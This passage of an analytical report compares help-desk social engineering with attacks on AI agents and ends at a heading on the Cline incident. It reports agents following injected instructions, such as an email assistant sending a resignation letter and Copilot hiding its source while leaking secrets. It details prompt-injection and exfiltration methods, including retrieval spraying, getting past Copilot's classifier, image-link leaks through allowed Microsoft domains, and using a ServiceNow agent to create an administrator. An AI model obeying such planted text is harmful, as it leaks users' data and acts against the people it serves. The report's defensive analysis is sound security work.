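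Clorox's caller allegedly never had to answer questions about personal details, but if Norman was right, such questions would not have stopped the Marks and Spencer intruders, so companies need a stronger check. Okta warned its customers at the end of August 2023, after the Clorox attack and before MGM's, that callers were persuading help desks to reset every MFA factor on highly privileged accounts. It advised help desks to verify callers visually, send a login challenge that the real employee could answer, or wait for a line manager's approval. In May 2025, after the attacks on British retailers, the National Cyber Security Centre told companies to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for highly privileged accounts.

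Okta's measures replace the clerk's impression of the caller with evidence from elsewhere, such as a second person or a device the company already recognizes, so the clerk doesn't have to get better at spotting liars. Clorox's MyID tool had a similar purpose. The difficulty, as at Meta, is the person who really has lost every usual proof of identity. An employee without a phone cannot answer a login challenge, so the company has to accept weaker evidence. An impostor can then take advantage of the weaker check by claiming to have lost a phone too.

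### OpenAI's three actors

In March 2026, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu of OpenAI argued that companies should manage the manipulation of AI agents the way they manage the social engineering of staff. Early prompt injections could be as simple as an instruction planted in a Wikipedia article. Shadwell and Spânu wrote that as models became less likely to obey such instructions, the most effective attacks came to resemble social engineering. To stop these attacks, a filter that screens text before it reaches the agent has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context, and such filters usually miss the more developed attacks. Shadwell and Spânu concluded that companies should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what a deceived agent can do.

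One model involves an employer, an agent who works for the employer, and the outsiders the agent deals with. For example, a support agent, human or AI, can issue refunds and gift cards. A customer may pretend that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm unless they get one. The employer gives the agent rules but expects outsiders to mislead the agent sometimes, so ordinary software limits how much any customer can receive and flags emails that look like phishing.

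OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. An attacker needs a way to influence the model, such as a web page it will read, and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link that carries private information to a stranger's server. OpenAI says the model refuses in most of the attacks it knows of, but gives no figures. For the rest, it built Safe Url to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission.

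The model fits the Clorox case well. Software could have blocked a second reset of the same MFA in one day, or required a second approver for anyone in IT security. Either rule would have interrupted the alleged sequence of calls without anyone having to judge whether the caller was lying. The first reset would still have gone through, because only evidence of identity could have prevented it.

Capping losses works less well for account recovery than for refunds. A shop can decide to tolerate 50 dollars of refund fraud per customer, but a single fraudulent password reset gives the attacker the entire account. The loss also falls mainly on the account's owner, who takes no part in the conversation and may not know it is happening. Meta can't sensibly decide to tolerate a few stolen accounts on their owners' behalf, so it needs to check each reset using something the real owner has. Clorox's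 rule about emailing the employee and the manager was an attempt to involve the owner, but only after the reset.

Indirect prompt injection creates a further difficulty because the three-actor model assumes that the agent knows which actor is speaking. A clerk may believe a caller who claims to be a vice-president, but he knows that the claim came over the phone and not from his own manager. An LLM receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, so it can mistake the email for something its developer wrote, a failure with no close counterpart in the clerk's job.

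### The Decoder's objection

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called an earlier version of the comparison misleading. OpenAI had made it when releasing a security update for the agent in its Atlas browser. The Decoder gave two reasons. First, social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models, which can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. Second, people can learn to recognize scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. The Decoder argued that OpenAI was shifting responsibility onto users, or at least implying that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

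An attack that OpenAI published with the update supports the argument about causes. OpenAI's automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. It is hard to imagine a human secretary doing this because a stranger's email told her to, though a tired or trusting one might believe a false invoice. OpenAI said that after the update the agent noticed this attempt and asked the user what to do. This result covers only one attack, and OpenAI conceded that firm guarantees were difficult.

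The argument about remedies is weaker, because training people has not solved social engineering either. Clorox says that its service-desk manager met weekly with the managers of Cognizant's team to review rules and updates, but that the agent still broke the rules on repeated calls. Okta's advice did not depend on staff becoming more alert.

OpenAI's March article also contains the best answer to the charge about responsibility, although OpenAI did not write it as a reply to The Decoder. The article recommends limits in software that the company controls. A cap on refunds does not depend on customers being vigilant, and a company that accepts that its agent will sometimes be fooled has more reason to build one.

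The answer is incomplete because OpenAI leaves some of the work to users. Safe Url sometimes asks them to approve a transmission. With the Atlas update, OpenAI advised them to check confirmation requests carefully, stay logged out of websites where possible and avoid broad instructions. A user who has approved twenty harmless requests may approve the next without reading it, which reintroduces the inattention that The Decoder regarded as a human weakness. Blocking every doubtful transmission would avoid this, but the agent would then fail at some tasks the user wanted done.

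OpenAI's advice can be right even if The Decoder is right about the cause. A bank limits how much cash a teller can pay out alone, and the limit is useful whether the teller is dishonest, careless or deceived. So if a similar limit worked on an AI agent, that would not show that the agent fails as people do. Experiments would need to test whether the same words deceive both people and agents.

### One flaw in every copy

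Help-desk staff also make mistakes independently of one another, whereas every copy of a bot may run the same model and code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impostors make 1,000 attempts to get a password reset, and that each attempt independently has a 5% chance of fooling the clerk who handles it. The expected number of wrongful resets is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. The total will fall between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time.

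Now suppose a bot answers all 1,000 attempts. There is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that lets every impostor through, and a 95% chance that it lets none through. The expected number of resets for impostors is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 218.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. If any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of errors over n attempts with an error rate of p is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. ρ is 0 for the independent clerks and 1 for the bot. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 23. Human clerks are never fully independent, because they share managers and manuals. If Clorox's fallback questions were easy to answer from public information, every clerk who followed the manual would have let in the same well-prepared impostor. Copies of a model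 are not perfectly correlated either, since their output can vary from one run to the next. The restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced worked in only half of its tests.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the flaw is. A web form that fails to compare two email addresses would also produce either 0 or 1,000 successful attacks, as would a model that obeys hidden text or a manual with one bad rule that every clerk follows. The number of successful attacks therefore shows how the bot and the clerks differ in scale, but it doesn't identify the cause. The roughly 20,000 accounts that attackers breached at Meta are evidence that many attempts met the same fault, but they don't show whether that fault was in the model or in the code behind it.

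The equal averages also assume that attackers would behave the same way in both cases, which they would not. An impostor who wants one particular account can keep phoning until he reaches a careless clerk. At 5% per call, he has a better than even chance of success within 14 calls. Against a bot without the flaw, every attempt fails, so the bot is usually the safer choice for that account. But if the bot does have the flaw, the first person to find it can tell others, as the hackers on Telegram did. Many more than 1,000 attempts will follow, and the bot's average loss will rise above the clerks'.

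OpenAI recommends giving an AI the controls that a human agent should have in a similar situation. Taken literally, this could miss a limit on the total number of requests granted, which a human help desk rarely needs because its staff can answer only so many calls in a day. A limit of one refund per customer restrains a single dishonest customer, but 1,000 impostors who each stay within it can still collect 1,000 refunds. A bot has no overall limit unless someone builds one, for example by having the software stop all resets when the hourly total rises far above normal.

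## Old authentication flaws in AI products: ServiceNow and McHire

Large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT requests and store records about staff and customers. When ServiceNow added AI agents to it, every customer's system came with the same built-in password. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, showed that an outsider could take over a customer's system with this password and an administrator's email address, an attack he named BodySnatcher. Paradox.ai, which makes a hiring chatbot for McDonald's, had left a test account open since 2019 with the password 123456. News coverage presented both cases as failures of AI security.

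The ServiceNow and McHire flaws both involve authentication, or establishing who a requester is. If a system gets this wrong, it can approve an impostor even when its authorization check works correctly.

### The shared secret and the email address

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a fixed workflow, such as filing a ticket or resetting a password, and can do only what a developer has set out in that workflow. Employees can reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. AppOmni explains that ServiceNow has to identify both the outside service and the employee. The service presents a secret to show that it is an approved integration, and ServiceNow then identifies the employee by linking them to a ServiceNow account.

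Costello found two faults in the new connections through which the AI agents used the same interface. The secret never changed and was identical for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer where the connections were active. The connections also linked people to accounts by email address alone. A stranger who supplied the secret and an administrator's email address could talk to the chatbot as that administrator, without going through the customer's usual login or MFA. Meta's attackers, by contrast, had to read a code sent to a mailbox, though the mailbox was their own.

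ServiceNow's own description is consistent with this. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, describes a vulnerability that could let an outsider impersonate a user and do anything that user was allowed to do. It lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and classifies the flaw under software that runs with unnecessary privileges, not under prompt injection.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later but did not publish the record of the flaw until January 2026. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers who run their own servers time to install the fix. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow knew of no attacks that used the flaw before the fix. BodySnatcher is therefore good evidence of how ServiceNow built the product,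 but it doesn't show whether or how real attackers used the flaw.

### What the AI agents added

Costello thought the impersonation alone posed little risk. An attacker could have a message passed to the customer's human support staff, asking them in the administrator's name to create an account for a contractor. But the staff's replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, so he couldn't read them.

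The agents made the same impersonation far more dangerous. Costello found an internal workflow that would run any active agent for a user with the right permissions, even if the customer had never made that agent available in a chat channel. One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create records in any database table, including those that store user accounts and their roles. Posing as the administrator, Costello told the agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role. He then set a password for the new account through the "Forgot Password?" page.

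The agent also supplied a detail that Costello couldn't see: the new user's identification number, which was needed to assign the role. He asked the agent to create the user and assign the role in one request, and it used the number from the first task to complete the second. An ordinary script could do this too, but a developer would have had to write one that created administrators and then make it available through the chatbot.

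ServiceNow had set the agent's record-creating tool to ask for confirmation before it acted. The request went to the address Costello couldn't read, but he expected it, so he waited a few seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. The safeguard worked only if the person in the conversation was the real administrator. If the request had gone to the administrator's phone, the administrator could have refused it before the change was made, whereas Clorox's emails reached managers only afterward.

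AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet discovered. "AI-driven" is a poor description of a shared password, though it suits the marketing of a company that sells a product to protect ServiceNow's agents. AppOmni's more modest claim, that agents amplify the impact of traditional flaws, has better support.

CyberScoop describes a different problem that AppOmni found on the same platform. A user with few privileges could plant instructions in a data field. When a more privileged user's agent later read the field, it could follow the instructions and recruit more powerful agents to help. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation. Because this attack depends on a model treating stored text as an instruction, it is much better evidence for a new class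 of flaw than BodySnatcher is. The two findings have different causes, although Costello presents them as one trend.

### McHire's password and record numbers

Job applicants at most McDonald's franchises used a site called McHire, where a chatbot named Olivia collected their contact details and preferred shifts and gave them a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site in June 2025 after seeing complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. Their ian.sh post, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, describes how they applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia. The injection failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies.

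They then found a login page for restaurant owners with a small link for Paradox's staff. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password, which logged them in as administrators of a test restaurant. To see how the system worked, they applied for a job at that restaurant and viewed their own application from the employer's side. The page requested the application by its record number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the site returned another applicant's personal details.

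Programmers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The software fetches whichever record the user names without checking whether that user may see it. McHire should have checked that the applicant's record belonged to the restaurant the user was logged in to, much as the shop's refund agent should check that an order belongs to the customer's account. Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the flaw, so a stronger password on the test account would not have fixed it.

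The McHire flaw put up to about 64 million records within reach, but how many people had details in them is unknown. Headlines said that it had exposed 64 million applicants, a figure that seems to come from the record number. If so, it counts records, and someone who applied three times might have three. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. It also says that Carroll and Curry downloaded seven records, five of which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

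Paradox emphasizes the five, which is a fair measure of the known harm but not of the risk. According to Carroll and Curry, the site also returned a token that would have let them log in as the applicant. Paradox says its records show that no other outsider used the test account, which nobody had logged in to since 2019. It does not say whether it checked for misuse of the record numbers by people with ordinary McHire accounts, who did not need the test account.

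Paradox's penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, had missed the problem. The company had also passed two security audits in 2019, but it told Krebs on Security (2025) that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Its trouble with passwords went beyond one forgotten test account. Krebs found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer in June 2025. Krebs also found that the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

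### The two products without the AI

McHire passes the replacement test. If applicants had filled in a plain web form, the same password and record numbers would have exposed their answers. The attack didn't involve deceiving Olivia, which was limited to preset replies and so may not have been an LLM. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the case. *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025), a news report copied in the database, gives the causes as a default login and an IDOR.

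Paradox disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' report and confirmed a fix for the record-number flaw by the next evening. Neither change required a different chatbot. Experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* list other controls that McHire lacked, such as MFA and a routine for closing dormant accounts, all of which companies used before LLMs.

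BodySnatcher would also have worked on a web form if the form accepted the same secret and email address and could create a record in any table. The attack might have been easier that way, since a form would not have needed a second message to confirm the change.

Costello also had a route to human support staff, so the agent can be compared with a human clerk more closely than usual. A support worker who received a request from the administrator's account might well have created the contractor's account. But a worker asked to make a stranger an administrator might have asked a question that Costello could neither have seen nor predicted. He couldn't see the agent's question either, but it was predictable enough for him to answer anyway. The agent was therefore probably easier to exploit than a clerk, although both would have relied on the software's false identification of the requester.

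Two old controls would have stopped the impersonation: a different secret for each customer, and a second factor before anyone was linked to an account. Costello says that MFA during linking would have stopped the attack, but he warns administrators that changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that links accounts must also carry out the MFA challenge. The agents would have kept all their functions, though employees would have faced an extra step. Costello suspects that ServiceNow chose its design to spare them that step.

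ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the secrets and withdraw the example agent. Withdrawing the agent limits the damage only by removing its capabilities, and customers can still build equally powerful agents.

### Whether agents multiply old flaws

The causes in both cases were old, as Meta says its faulty code path was, but AI may still have made BodySnatcher more likely and more harmful. The expected harm from flaws of this kind is roughly N × r × d, where N is the number of connections between outsiders and privileged functions, r is the chance that a connection has an exploitable flaw, and d is the average damage from an exploit. Deploying agents could raise all three even if the causes of the flaws stay the same.

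BodySnatcher is good evidence that AI agents can make an old flaw more damaging. An impostor with the same false login could only have sent a one-way message to the support desk without the agents, but could control the whole system through them. The damage came from a tool that could write to any table. A programmer could have connected such a tool to a form, but few would have a reason to, because a form serves a particular task. Companies buy agents partly to handle requests that nobody planned for, which gives developers a reason to attach very general tools.

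The case also offers some evidence that adding connections can make an old weakness more serious. Costello told The Stack that the flaw arose when ServiceNow extended an old chatbot and reused a credential that had previously given access to fairly limited functions. A weak login that may be tolerable when it leads only to a ticket form becomes a serious flaw when someone connects an agent behind it, even if the login itself doesn't change.

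There is much less evidence that haste to deploy agents makes each connection more likely to be flawed. ServiceNow may have been in a hurry, but a team with plenty of time could have made the same choice for convenience. The McHire case suggests neglect, since Paradox created the test account about three years before ChatGPT appeared. Companies can also rush any fashionable technology into use, so haste would not be specific to LLMs.

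Products without AI also treat email addresses as proof of identity. In June 2023 the security company Descope disclosed a flaw called nOAuth, which affects some applications that offer a "Log in with Microsoft" button. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker changes the email address on his own Microsoft account to the victim's, which Microsoft's system allows without verifying the address. An application that identifies people by email then logs him in to the victim's account.

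The identity-security company Semperis (2025) looked for this flaw in 104 online business applications that connect to Microsoft's login system and found it in 9. In a follow-up in October and November 2025, Semperis's Woodruff tested 38 more and found the flaw in 2. In total, 11 of the 142 applications were vulnerable, or about 8%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 13% if the applications were a random sample, but they were not chosen randomly, and SecurityWeek cautions that it is hard to know how the results apply to other software.

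A rate of 8% more than two years after the disclosure shows that developers make this mistake even when they aren't building AI agents. To learn whether they make it more often when they are, someone would have to run the same tests on comparable products with and without agents. If the true rates were 8% and 16%, the comparison would need about 260 products of each kind, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The products should also be similar in age, because new features may have more flaws than old ones whether or not they use AI. The testers would have to choose products before knowing about their flaws, because security companies have a commercial reason to search AI products harder.

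ServiceNow's other flaws would make a useful comparison within one company. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June 2026 ServiceNow changed part of its platform that had let outsiders query customers' data without logging in. ServiceNow later said the queries had more likely come from researchers or customers testing the system than from criminals, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform Now Exploited* (2026). Neither account mentions an AI agent. In August, Techzine reported four more flaws, including an SQL injection.

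Separating the flaws that involve AI from those that don't would be hard because ServiceNow's platform has "AI" in its name. ThaiCERT describes the ServiceNow AI Platform as the new name for the Now Platform, while Techzine treats it as a separate layer for agents. A flaw in the "AI Platform" may therefore not involve a model.

The effect on damage would be easier to measure. Testers could use the same stolen or false login on many customers' systems and record what they could reach with the agents switched on and then off. If the agents consistently gave an impostor more power, companies would have good reason to restrict the agents' tools, even if flawed logins were no more common in AI products than in others.

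## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Unlike the attacks on Meta's assistant, ServiceNow's login and McHire, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot required the model to mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from its user. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats, and only employees can talk to it. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak private data by sending an employee one email. The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, only required the employee to ask Copilot a question later, not to click on anything.

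### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's account of the attack. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for material relevant to a question and puts it into the model's context along with the question. The search includes the employee's mailbox, so anyone who can email the employee can add to what Copilot searches.

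The attacker wants Copilot to retrieve his email as often as possible. Such search software commonly represents each passage of text as a point in a space, with passages of similar meaning close together, and fetches those nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point and matches few questions, so Aim wrote a long one that repeated its instructions under headings for topics employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics but does not say how often, so it is unclear how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

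Microsoft had a classifier to screen out prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the email as if to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. When an employee asked about a topic the email covered, Copilot put the email into the model's context alongside the company's own documents. The model then followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server.

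Copilot couldn't send emails, so the information had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen. Copilot removed links to outside sites if they were in the usual notation, but it missed a variant that puts the address at the end of the text, like a footnote. The employee would still have had to click an ordinary link, but a browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears, and the request includes the image's whole address, with the secret in it.

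The attack also had to get past a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load images from. Microsoft's list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include several of Microsoft's own services. Aim first found a SharePoint service that would forward a request to an outside server, but only after the employee accepted an invitation. Aim then found a Teams service that needed no invitation. Copilot's answer included an image with a Teams address, and Teams forwarded the image request, which contained the secret, to the attacker's server.

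The email also asked its recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### Which steps needed a language model

Reddy and Gujral based their case study on public information and did not reproduce the attack. They matched each step of the attack to a category in a 2021 list of common web-software flaws published by OWASP, a security foundation. The table below gives their categories, and the last column shows whether each step depends on an LLM. Server-side request forgery means getting a server to make a request on the attacker's behalf.

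| Step | Older category | Does it depend on an LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter lets through an email with disguised instructions | Injection | Yes, because the instructions do nothing unless a model reads them |
| The software retrieves the email along with internal documents | Broken access control, insecure design | No, a search engine can also return both |
| The model writes a secret into a link, and the link filter misses it | Injection, insecure design | The writing does, the faulty filter does not |
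| The browser loads an image automatically | Server-side request forgery, or none | No |
| Teams fetches the attacker's address | Server-side request forgery, insecure design | No |
| The answer leaves out the email as a source | Logging and monitoring failures | Yes |

Every step fits an older category, including those that depend on an LLM. This reflects the breadth of the categories more than the nature of the attack, since "injection" can cover almost any failure to keep data apart from commands. The public records also use broad categories. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government copy of the record, lists EchoLeak as command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft now puts it in the broader class of injection flaws. Prompt injection had its own entry, CWE-1427, by then, but Microsoft used neither that entry nor Aim's new term.

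EchoLeak depended on both a flaw in the model and several older web flaws. The model followed an outsider's instructions in an email and selected the secret, and the older flaws let it leave the company. If the model had ignored the email, Teams would have had no secret to pass on. If Teams had blocked requests to unknown servers, the model would still have followed the instructions, but the secret would have stayed on the screen of an employee who was entitled to see it.

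### Aim's claim that the flaw is new

Aim Security calls the central step an "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines this as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside a company should not be able to make Copilot use the company's internal documents. *EchoLeak*, a page where Aim also promotes its protection against such attacks, calls scope violations "a new threat that is unique to AI applications".

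Ravia himself is more moderate, writing that indirect prompt injection is the best existing classification and that scope violations are a narrower type within it. He defends the narrower name by comparing it to "stack overflow", which is a type of buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Naming the stack type helped engineers develop stack canaries, which are known values that a program places in memory and checks for damage before continuing.

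A program can check a canary by comparing it with a known value. Checking for a scope violation is much harder because it depends on what the user consented to. The new term describes the harm well, but it doesn't define a test that code can run. Suppose a supplier emails an employee to ask for the latest sales forecast, and she asks Copilot to help her reply. Copilot may need to look up the forecast, but her request doesn't show whether she wants the supplier to have it.

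Ravia also compares the attack to a much older one. On Unix systems, a "suid" program runs with its owner's privileges instead of those of the person who starts it, so a badly written one can let an ordinary user reach protected files. In his comparison, the email is the program with few privileges and the LLM is the suid program that acts for it. Ravia argues that the flaw is new, but his comparison describes a confused deputy without using the term.

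The method of getting the data out was not new either. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, published on the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributed them all to what he calls the lethal trifecta: the combination, in one system, of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Ravia answered that in earlier attacks the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or file, or the attacker could steal only limited kinds of data.

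Willison is probably right that EchoLeak belongs with the earlier attacks. But those attacks also targeted LLM systems, so his point concerns whether EchoLeak was new in 2025, not whether this kind of attack repeats flaws from before LLMs. The confused deputy is a stronger argument that it does, but Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here. Copilot reads the outsider's email and the company's files with the same employee's authority, and she is entitled to read both. The software would need to identify which words in the context led the model to write the link, and no one can yet reliably separate instructions from data inside a model.

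EchoLeak's severity scores reflect a disagreement about whether the damage spread beyond the component that contained the flaw. Microsoft judged that it did, which is partly why it rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10. Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database judged that it did not, and gave 7.5. GCVE's published record includes both scores.

### A search engine and a human assistant in Copilot's place

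Suppose the employee had used a keyword search engine instead of Copilot. A search for the company's leave policy might have returned the attacker's email, because the email contained those words, but the engine would have displayed the instructions without following them. If it also displayed the email's images, the attacker could have learned that someone had opened the email. But he would have had to choose the image's address when he wrote the email, so it could not contain a secret he did not yet know. Copilot's model wrote the address after it had read the company's documents. The attack fails against the search engine, as the new-class view predicts. This is the opposite of the result for McHire.

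A human assistant with access to the mailbox is a closer match for Copilot, but the result is less clear. An assistant might well fall for ordinary phishing, such as an email that asked for confidential figures for compliance reasons. To carry out EchoLeak, she would have to come across the email while looking up the leave policy for her boss, search the files for the most sensitive item, put it in the address of an image, and paste the image into her answer without explaining why. Only an exceptionally obedient assistant would do all this, and any assistant would know that the email came from outside the company and that her boss had asked about something else.

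The technical instructions alone are not a fair reason to reject the social-engineering view, because the attacker could adapt them and ask the human assistant to reply with the figures. This might succeed, but only if the assistant believed the story about compliance. It isn't clear that Copilot's model needed a story. Ravia says the email was worded to get past the classifier, which relied on malicious text being addressed to an AI. Aim did not report whether a blunter email would have worked with the classifier switched off.

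OpenAI has observed that successful prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering. This may be partly because models now respond to the same pressures as people. It may also be because filters catch text that looks like an attack on a machine, so attackers write text that looks like office correspondence. In the second case, the human tone would help the text get past the filter, but its success would not be evidence that it also persuades the model.

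### Microsoft's fix and the lack of known victims

Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, says that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to act, and that nobody had exploited it. Aim says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

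None of these statements explains how Microsoft checked. The company may have had useful records, since the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, but victims would have had little reason to report anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, not that anyone lost data. So EchoLeak, the incident that best supports the view that LLMs have created a new cause of security failures, has no known victims, while the missing check at Meta led to about 20,000 breached accounts.

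The advisory doesn't describe the fix, but Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and footnote-style links from incoming external emails. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes labels that companies can use to stop Copilot from processing external emails, and a planned feature to keep it away from emails marked as sensitive, but warns that these controls may make Copilot less useful. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim's page says companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. This option may have been added later.

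These measures get different results on the repair test. Blocking the images is an old remedy that takes almost nothing away from employees, who rarely need Copilot's answers to load pictures from strangers' servers. Ignoring external email deals with the cause, but it makes Copilot much less useful to people such as salespeople, who want it to read messages from customers. In a theoretical analysis of possible defences, Reddy and Gujral also expect strict image rules to stop the automatic leak, and expect that labelling outside text as untrusted would not be enough on its own.

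Controls that predate LLMs could therefore fix EchoLeak as Aim built it. Whether they are enough depends on how many other ways data can leave Copilot.

### More ways out of Copilot

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another leak from Copilot. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim clicks one link and the attacker can then take emails, login codes and meeting details. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes the attack as combining a prompt injection, a timing error in the code that cleans up Copilot's answers, and a request forgery through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. EchoLeak used a very similar combination, with Teams instead of Bing. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) says the company had fully mitigated the flaw by 4 June and knew of no exploitation.

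The researchers who found EchoLeak later reported three more ways for an email to make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Cato Networks had bought their company, Aim, in September 2025, and Simonovich (2026) announced the new attacks in *ReLeak* in December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes them. In the first, Copilot put a secret in the address of an image, and Bing fetched that address. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software visited it. In the third, Copilot ran Python code that sent the secret out directly, although Microsoft had meant to cut that code off from the internet.

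According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. It complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and warned that the same weakness can leak data in more ways as Copilot becomes able to take more actions.

Cato sells AI security, but its three findings support the complaint. Emails could still direct the model after Microsoft had closed EchoLeak's exit and improved its filters. A defender of the older view can reply that all three exits were conventional mistakes, and that a company that let Teams fetch web addresses supplied by strangers in 2025 should have checked Bing. This criticism of Microsoft is fair, but it is harder to apply to the document and code features, which employees want because they let Copilot do more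 than answer in text. Each such feature needs its own restrictions as long as an outsider's email can influence how Copilot uses it.

Cato also used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Attackers can use the same method, and if it makes attack routes easier to find, a vendor that closes them one at a time may fall behind.

### Similar flaws at other vendors

Several findings against Copilot could reflect one company's design. The same basic weakness has, however, appeared in assistants from other vendors:

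- **Grok, August 2026:** Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that encrypted instructions, which the model decrypted itself, leaked users' full chat histories without a click.
- **ChatGPT, September 2026:** Check Point Research got ChatGPT to pass a user's Gmail data to an attacker's session through storage that different accounts shared, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.
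- **Manus, October 2026:** Salt Labs sent an email containing disguised code, which the agent decoded and ran on its server, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

In the discussion of Meta, Clive Robinson warned that a model might read an encrypted message that a filter cannot, and the Grok attack is a working example. The Manus attack also defeated a filter. Manus had recognized a plainer malicious email and warned the user, but when the email was disguised, the warning came after the code had run. Like EchoLeak, the attack arrived by email, but Salt Labs demonstrated code execution rather than a data leak.

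The ChatGPT case is more mixed. OpenAI had isolated each account's workspace, but every workspace could reach an internal service for installing software, where one account could leave notes that another could read. This is an old kind of isolation failure. The attacker also had to get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check the notes. The model then followed the instructions in them while answering the victim's question normally. OpenAI has since closed this route.

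Most of the examples listed are from 2026, but the pattern is older. Willison had counted a dozen affected products by June 2025, and OpenAI's test with the resignation letter was also that year. AppOmni's attack through a ServiceNow data field worked similarly. The weakness is systematic by the definition used here, because products from separate companies fail when a model reads an outsider's text and has access to something the outsider wants.

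How often these assistants fail is much less certain. Security companies choose which assistants to attack, publish their successes and often sell a remedy. Copilot may appear so often because it is weak, or because so many businesses use it that its flaws attract more attention. Models differed widely in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark, so we shouldn't assume that every assistant is equally exposed. A fairer comparison would involve sending the same emails to many assistants with similar access and publishing the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

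## A GitHub issue that reached Cline's release credentials

EchoLeak had no known victims, but eight months after its disclosure, a prompt injection probably contributed to an unauthorized software release. On 17 February 2026, someone published a version of Cline, an open-source AI tool for programmers, that installed a second program on users' computers without asking them. The week before, a researcher had shown how a stranger could steal Cline's release credentials by writing instructions in the title of a public bug report. In December 2024, an attacker had taken a very similar route into Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, without using a language model at any step. Comparing the two incidents helps isolate what the model changed.

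### From the issue title to the release tokens

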